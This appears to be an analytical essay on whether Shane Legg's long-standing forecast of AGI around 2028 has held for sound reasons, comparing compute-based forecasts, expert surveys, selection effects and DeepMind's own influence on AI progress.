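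Richard Sutton wants to go much further and build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Oak Lab, which he founded for this purpose with his former student Khurram Javed. They argue that an agent's knowledge will always need updating because the world is so much more complex than the agent. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that regularly resets a few little-used units in a network. The published evidence for that method mainly concerns a different problem, the gradual loss of the ability to learn new tasks. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed that this loss occurs in networks trained on a long series of tasks and that resetting units prevents it, but a network that can still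 learn won't necessarily remember what it learned before.

Legg's December 2025 proposal combines the two approaches by keeping new events in a store and later training the model on them. This resembles how the brain learns according to complementary learning systems theory. AI companies already do something similar when they train a new model on records of how people used the previous one, but this takes months and teaches every user's model the same things.

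Legg's definition does not require a particular design. The testers he would ask to look for failures could give a system an ordinary office job and see whether it did the work better in its third month than in its first. If a system with fixed weights and very good notes improved as much as a typical new employee, it would pass that part of the test. Legg would then have been right that memory was missing, but wrong to expect that supplying it would take a new architecture.

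## Have the dates held because the reasoning was sound, or by coincidence?

In September 2026, while Legg and Hassabis still counted memory among the missing pieces, two other leading industry figures declared that AGI had already arrived. If those two were right, anyone can now check the founders' forecast dates.

### Has AGI already arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of that month. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said of AGI, "I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. According to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), he said OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Huang had made such a declaration before, and TechSpot (2026) wrote that he sounded like someone trying to sell more chips.

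The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on AGI, pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a test. It compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. These include the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the employment test, in which a machine must do the jobs people are paid for. Many of these tests had not been run on Astra. The scores OpenAI reported were uneven, with 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI had also put forward a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model produced it and Astra only formalised and checked it. As with Legg's proto-AGI forecast, the existence of these abilities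 in separate systems does not mean that one system has them all.

Legg told the Financial Times that the claim was premature (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). According to a Chinese account of the same interview, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), he did not think Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work. He kept his estimate of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028.

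This put Legg in an odd position, because in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he had predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. That prediction can hardly fail, since anyone who denies that AGI has arrived can be called a sceptic. But Legg had a good reason to agree with Brockman and Huang. September 2026 falls at the 48th percentile of the curve fitted to his 2009 figures, so accepting their claim would have made his forecast look nearly perfect. However, he works for a competitor of OpenAI, which gives him a reason not to concede that OpenAI got there first.

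Still, his warning about sceptics has some basis. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester objected that Marcus had helped to write a definition of AGI based on ten abilities, and then argued from a different standard. That standard was a list of ten tasks that Marcus had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and a system would have to complete at least eight of them. Forrester thought several of the tasks were closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and accused independent critics of moving the goalposts.

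In March 2026 Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, proposed a more systematic way to settle the matter. Their framework divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, reasoning, memory, learning, attention and social cognition. As Fortune (2026) describes it, evaluators would test a system on all ten and compare its performance with people's. This would show where a system falls short, which a single score can hide. Someone would still have to decide how well a system must do on each faculty, and which people to compare it with. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age (2026) that there would probably never be a single test, because the G in AGI stands for "general".

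Legg's forecast relies on a weaker definition of AGI than his own organisation uses. He, Hassabis and Google's James Manyika direct the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September. Constantin reports that the institute's opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and that the institute expects the remaining gaps "to be closed soon". This definition is closer to Legg's full AGI than to the minimal AGI he expects by 2028.

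Nobody can tell yet whether the dates are right. They have held only in the weaker sense that 2028 is still a serious estimate seventeen years after Legg published his forecast, and some well-informed people expect AGI sooner. That is surprising enough to need explaining, whatever happens in 2028.

### Right for the right reasons

A forecast is right for the right reasons if its premises were true and its date depended on them. Suppose someone correctly says that it is three o'clock. They were right by luck if they read the time from a stopped clock, because they falsely assumed it was working. They were also right by luck if they had already decided it was three o'clock before looking at a working clock, because the clock made no difference to their answer.

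One can test whether a date depends on a premise by asking what the forecaster would have said if the premise had been different. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) suggests a related exercise for models of technological progress, which is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently in some way the model ignores and ask whether its prediction would still have come true.

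Legg chose his date before he had his brain-inspired plan, so the date did not depend on the plan, and discouraging news from neuroscience would probably have changed his route more than his timetable. The date did depend on computing power, but only weakly. In the trend he drew in 2009, computing power doubled about every fourteen months, so if computers had been ten times slower than he expected, they would have caught up in just under four years.

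At least five explanations could account for the survival of his date, and more than one may be true.

### Computing power, whichever algorithm won

Growth in computing power may have determined roughly when AGI became possible, with researchers finding some workable algorithm once they had powerful enough machines. If so, people who based their forecasts on computing power should have arrived at similar dates even when they disagreed about algorithms.

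The roboticist Hans Moravec is a good test of the reasoning because he used the brain to estimate how much computing power a machine would need, but did not expect neuroscientists to supply the software. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves at the rate researchers get faster hardware. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled thinking in the 1970s that increasingly powerful computers would be a platform for evolving the algorithms. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas, joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec forecast a freely moving machine with a human's intellectual capabilities by 2040.

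Kurzweil looks like another such case, but he relied on neuroscience more than Legg did. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, analyzed his 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and quotes him as writing that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, because brain-scan resolution and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year. AI Impacts objects that he never worked out whether this would produce the software by the time the hardware was ready.

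The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined the same two ideas in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He expected superhuman AI within the first third of this century, by about 2033. He estimated that imitating the brain would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, and that the fastest supercomputers would pass the higher figure between 2015 and 2024. The supercomputer Fugaku had passed it by 2020. But Bostrom also wrote that backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a neural network's connections, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and did not scale well. His date is still plausible, even though he dismissed the method that developers now use to train every leading language model.

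Surveys from the same period gave later dates. At AGI-09, a conference for AGI researchers in March 2009, the median date for even odds of a machine passing a Turing test was 2040, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) asked participants at an Oxford conference about human-level machine intelligence. The median date was 2050, with only a 10% chance by 2028. Among later surveys of AI researchers collected by AI Impacts, the 2022 survey gave 2060 and the 2023 survey gave 2047.

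| Forecast | Date | What would arrive | Where the algorithms would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | By about 2033 | Superintelligence | Learning methods like the brain's |
| Moravec, 1999 | By 2040 | A mobile robot with human intellect | Work on ever faster computers |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | By 2029 | A machine that passes the Turing test | Reverse-engineering the brain |
| Legg, 2009 | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | Roughly human-level AGI | An outline from the brain, the rest from machine learning |
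| AGI-09 attendees, 2009 | 2040 (median) | A machine that passes the Turing test | A mixture of approaches |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 2050 (median) | Human-level machine intelligence | No single view |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 2060 (median) | Human-level AI | No single view |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 (median) | Human-level AI | No single view |

The four forecasters who reasoned from computing power gave dates between 2025 and 2040, while the surveys gave 2040 to 2060. This is what one would expect if computing power mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The forecasts do not all predict the same thing, though, and the four are closer to one repeated argument than to four independent successes. Legg got his idea from Kurzweil, and Bostrom based his lower estimate of the brain's speed on Moravec's study of the retina.

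Moravec's argument also produced different dates as he revised it. When he first wrote it up in 1974, he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a machine with the brain's power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he hoped a supercomputer would match the brain in about twenty. By the mid-1980s he had settled on a $10,000 computer in 2020 or 2030. Over the same period, his estimate of the brain's computing power rose from 10^12 operations a second to 10^13, and it later reached 10^14.

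Faster growth in computing partly made up for these revisions. The more serious problem was that computers reached the estimated power of a human brain and nothing like human intelligence followed. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers, at a cost of about $6 million, into a machine that exceeded 10^13 operations a second, which matched a human brain by Moravec's estimate from the 1980s. Japan's K computer reached Legg's estimate of 10^16 in November 2011. A forecaster who knows when the hardware will be ready must still add a delay for the software, and the argument includes no estimate of its length.

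Armstrong and Sotala make this criticism in general terms. They distinguish insight, which nobody can schedule, from "grind", progress that comes from a known amount of work and money. An argument from computing power assumes that grind is enough to reach AGI, so it is valid only if its author has shown that no new insight is needed, and Legg had not shown this.

The distinction now looks less sharp than it did in 2012. Armstrong and Sotala chose the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight nobody could date, and its age suggested to them that a solution was probably not close. VentureBeat reported that Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026, using the proof-checking language Lean. Enough computing power can evidently produce some kinds of insight, once somebody has found an algorithm that turns computation into reasoning. That makes Moravec's view more credible than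 it seemed, but it does not explain why the algorithm appeared when it did.

Computing power was therefore a good reason to expect AGI in roughly the second quarter of this century, but it cannot explain why Legg chose 2028 rather than 2038.

### Two errors that cancelled

Legg and Hassabis expected too much from brain research, which should have made their dates too early. They also did not foresee how far developers could get by scaling up text prediction, which should have made their dates too late. If these errors happened to be about the same size, they would cancel out and the dates would hold despite the faulty reasoning.

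People who made only one of the errors should then have missed in a predictable direction. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who had great faith in brain research, told a TED conference in July 2009 that his team could build a detailed computer model of a human brain within ten years, but nobody has done so yet.

The AGI-09 attendees made the opposite error. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) asked 21 of them how much difference $100 billion a year in funding would make to AGI research. Most thought it would make little. Several thought it would slow progress, because scholars would concentrate on money and administration, and many believed that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. No single technical approach had strong support, but most favoured combining several. The attendees underrated scale, and they didn't share Legg's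 confidence that the brain already provided the outline of a design. Their median date was more than a decade later than his. AI Impacts suspects that attendees of such conferences are unusually optimistic about AGI, so general pessimism is unlikely to explain their later date.

Their date already looks too late, at least for casual conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. However, the survey's organisers had encouraged respondents who asked to assume a one-hour test, which is harder.

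Hassabis's changing dates also fit this explanation. He has said that by 2018 or 2019 he had realised neuroscience's influence on AI was probably past its peak, and in March 2022 he put AGI ten or twenty years away. One would expect roughly that forecast from someone who had given up the first error but only partly corrected the second. His dates then moved earlier as language models improved.

Two unrelated errors would cancel only with some luck. Suppose the errors are independent and each shifts a date earlier or later with a standard deviation of ten years. Their combined effect then has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 years, and the date would end up within three years of the truth only about 17% of the time.

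But the errors may not have been independent. When one approach disappoints, researchers and investors move to another, which limits the delay that a wrong guess about algorithms can cause. Armstrong and Sotala accept that the timing of AGI would be easier to predict if several different insights could each lead to it, though they want good grounds for assuming so. Legg had some grounds, since his thesis discussed three routes to AGI and his 2009 post named several kinds of generative model that might perform the cortex's function. Cancellation explains Hassabis's record better than Legg's, because Legg relied less on neuroscience and so had a smaller error to cancel.

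### One accurate forecaster among many

So many people have predicted when AGI will arrive that some were bound to be right. Legg deserves more credit if people noticed his forecast before it began to look right than if they noticed it afterward.

Suppose a forecaster who reasons soundly has a 60% chance of naming an accurate date, and one who guesses has a 20% chance. If someone picks a forecaster in advance and the date proves accurate, sound reasoning was three times as likely as guessing to produce that result. A person who started with even odds should then be 75% confident that the reasoning was sound. A miss would be twice as likely from guessing as from sound reasoning (80% against 40%). Since AGI has not clearly arrived, nobody yet knows which ratio applies to Legg.

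Now suppose someone looks back over twenty forecasters and picks out one who succeeded. If all twenty were guessing, the chance that every one missed is 0.8^20, or just over 1%, so at least one would succeed about 99% of the time. If all twenty reasoned soundly, at least one success would be practically certain. The ratio has fallen from 3 to about 1.01, so finding a successful forecaster is almost no evidence that the group reasoned soundly.

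A single successful forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster reasoned soundly. If exactly one of the twenty forecasters reasons soundly, a random pick from those who succeeded will find that person about 15% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick from all twenty. Counting all the successes would be more informative, because about four forecasters would succeed if all twenty were guessing and about twelve if all reasoned soundly.

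Armstrong and Sotala had a database of 95 predicted dates for human-level AI, going back to 1950, and these dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did many of the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without it arriving. Legg's most likely year was about 16 years away when he named it, and his mean was about 19, so his forecast was typical.

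One well-known conclusion of that study, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had mistaken a spreadsheet column recording how people reached their predictions for one recording whether they were experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title. The predictions still clustered when Armstrong redid the analysis, with 54% of those by AGI researchers falling 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

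These figures can be used to check the 20% assumed for guessing. An AGI researcher who gave the usual answer in 2009 would have named a year between 2019 and 2034. If those answers were evenly spread, 7/16 of them would fall in the seven years from 2025 to 2031, which is about 24% of all predictions by AGI researchers. Legg could therefore have come within three years of 2028 about a quarter of the time by repeating a colleague's prediction.

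The attendees surveyed at AGI-09 are a real example of such a group. According to a 2010 blog post, also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, the survey's chart shows that 42% of the 21 attendees, or about nine, expected a machine to pass the Turing test within ten to twenty years, which from 2009 means between 2019 and 2029. Few people remember those nine, or Tim Tyler, who commented under Legg's 2009 post that his own estimate, published in October 2008, was the same year as Legg's.

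Legg is famous because he helped to found DeepMind, which gives some protection against this kind of selection. He published his date before DeepMind existed, people began arguing with him about it almost at once, and anyone following the company could have tracked his forecast from the start. He also kept roughly the same date in 2022, when the researchers in AI Impacts' survey were forecasting 2060. Armstrong and Sotala recommend that forecasters break their problem into parts and make interim predictions that people can check, because experts do badly without feedback. Legg did both every year, unlike most of the people in their database.

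Even if AGI arrives in 2028, his success should still count as less than three-to-one evidence of skill. The interim predictions, whose results were mixed, are better evidence because there were several and nobody selected them in hindsight.

### New reasons for an old number

Legg may also have kept his forecast date while replacing the reasoning behind it. He based his forecast on supercomputers and the brain in 2009 and on language models in 2023, but the year he predicted stayed the same. In September 2026, according to 凤凰网, he said that AI capabilities were advancing "very, very fast".

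His probabilities raise a further doubt. As a deadline approaches, a forecaster normally learns whether the event will happen, so the probability should move towards 0% or 100%. Legg's probability barely changed, from about 57% on his 2009 curve to 50% in September 2026, by which point more than nine-tenths of the time had passed. The 65% attributed to him in November would be his first clear move.

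Every year without AGI should have lowered his estimate, and every year of unexpectedly fast progress should have raised it. An innocent explanation is that these effects may have balanced. Such a close balance for so long would be a coincidence, but not an extraordinary one, since he gave few exact probabilities in between. He may also have been attached to a number that people associated with him.

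Kurzweil has been more open about keeping his forecast date. He told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that he had "consistently said 2029" for a functioning artificial brain. When Science Friday asked him in 2024 whether his date for the Turing test still stood, he saw no reason to change it but said a machine would probably pass sooner, which means 2029 was no longer the date he actually expected.

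Hassabis, by contrast, revised his date when his expectations changed. 24matins attributes part of his new confidence to progress in autonomous agents, which he described as a kind of dress rehearsal for AGI. It also reports his admission that he now speaks more urgently to get governments, economists and the public to take the prospect seriously. His recent dates may therefore be a warning as well as an estimate.

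It was reasonable for Legg to base his forecast on language models once they appeared, even though he had not foreseen them. If AGI arrives in 2028, the 50% chance he gave in 2023 will have been a good judgement about language models, which he could already use by then. But its arrival will be much weaker evidence that he understood in 2009 how AGI would come about.

### Did DeepMind bring the date closer?

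Legg may have helped make his prediction come true, which most forecasters cannot do. The prediction led him to return to university and eventually to found a company to build AGI. If he did help, progress should have depended on work by DeepMind or by rivals it provoked.

There is good evidence of both. In 2017 Legg and two DeepMind colleagues worked with OpenAI researchers on a way to train programs by reinforcement learning from people's judgements of their behaviour. OpenAI later used this approach to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. The whole industry learned from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments how much text to use in training. DeepMind also influenced its main rival indirectly. In May 2015, when Google owned DeepMind, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI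 that December.

Researchers outside DeepMind took the most important steps towards language models. Google Brain's researchers helped invent the transformer, and OpenAI scaled it up while DeepMind concentrated on agents and games. Without DeepMind, somebody would probably have built a large language model at about the same time, although they might have taken longer to learn how to train it well or to raise the money.

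A forecast can be accurate without being sound if it comes true because the forecaster believed it, rather than because its premises were right. These two explanations are hard to separate in Legg's case. He argued that growing computing power would give people an increasing incentive to look for learning algorithms, and DeepMind's founders were among those people. If others would have responded to the same incentive, DeepMind's influence is part of what he predicted. His argument is in doubt only if the field would have moved much more slowly without DeepMind, which is unlikely because the transformer and GPT-3 came from outside the company.

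### The founders' own verdict

At Stanford in 2026, the university's president asked Hassabis what had gone according to plan and what had not. In the transcript McDowell published that June, Hassabis answered that the "broad arcs" of the plan had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps", and that the technology might even have turned out better than he had imagined twenty years earlier. He said that "probably the only surprise" on the scientific side was how well transformers worked for language and that they could learn it from the internet without acting in the world. Legg has not given such a direct verdict, but he, Manyika and Hassabis introduce the DeepMind Institute on its website with the words "As we near AGI".

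Hassabis has a strong case for the second half of the plan, using intelligence to solve everything else. He told the Stanford audience that most people had thought protein structure prediction was at least ten or twenty years from having enough data and the right algorithms. Laboratories had worked out only about 150,000 structures in fifty years. AlphaFold learned from these to predict the structures of some 200 million proteins. DeepMind did this without a large language model or AGI, and gave the predictions away. Hassabis said that three million researchers now use them, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

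His verdict is much less convincing for the first half, building AGI. The exception he made for language covers the method behind most of the progress since 2020. Without that method, the "broad arcs" amount to a prediction that AGI would come and be useful, which would have fitted almost any successful route.

Hassabis himself raised an even stronger objection. He said he would have preferred scientists to build AGI slowly and carefully in something like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, while releasing specialised systems such as AlphaFold along the way. He said this was his vision, and that DeepMind had been following it until chatbots set off a commercial race. He estimated that AGI would have arrived "maybe 10 years later" under that plan.

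In the same conversation, Hassabis expected AGI in about 2030, so his preferred course would have led to it in about 2040. Some of the extra decade would have been spent on deliberate caution, so his estimate does not prove that DeepMind's methods were slower. But the 2010 plan was supposed to take twenty years, and by his figures it is on schedule only because a rival's chatbot forced DeepMind to abandon its intended approach.
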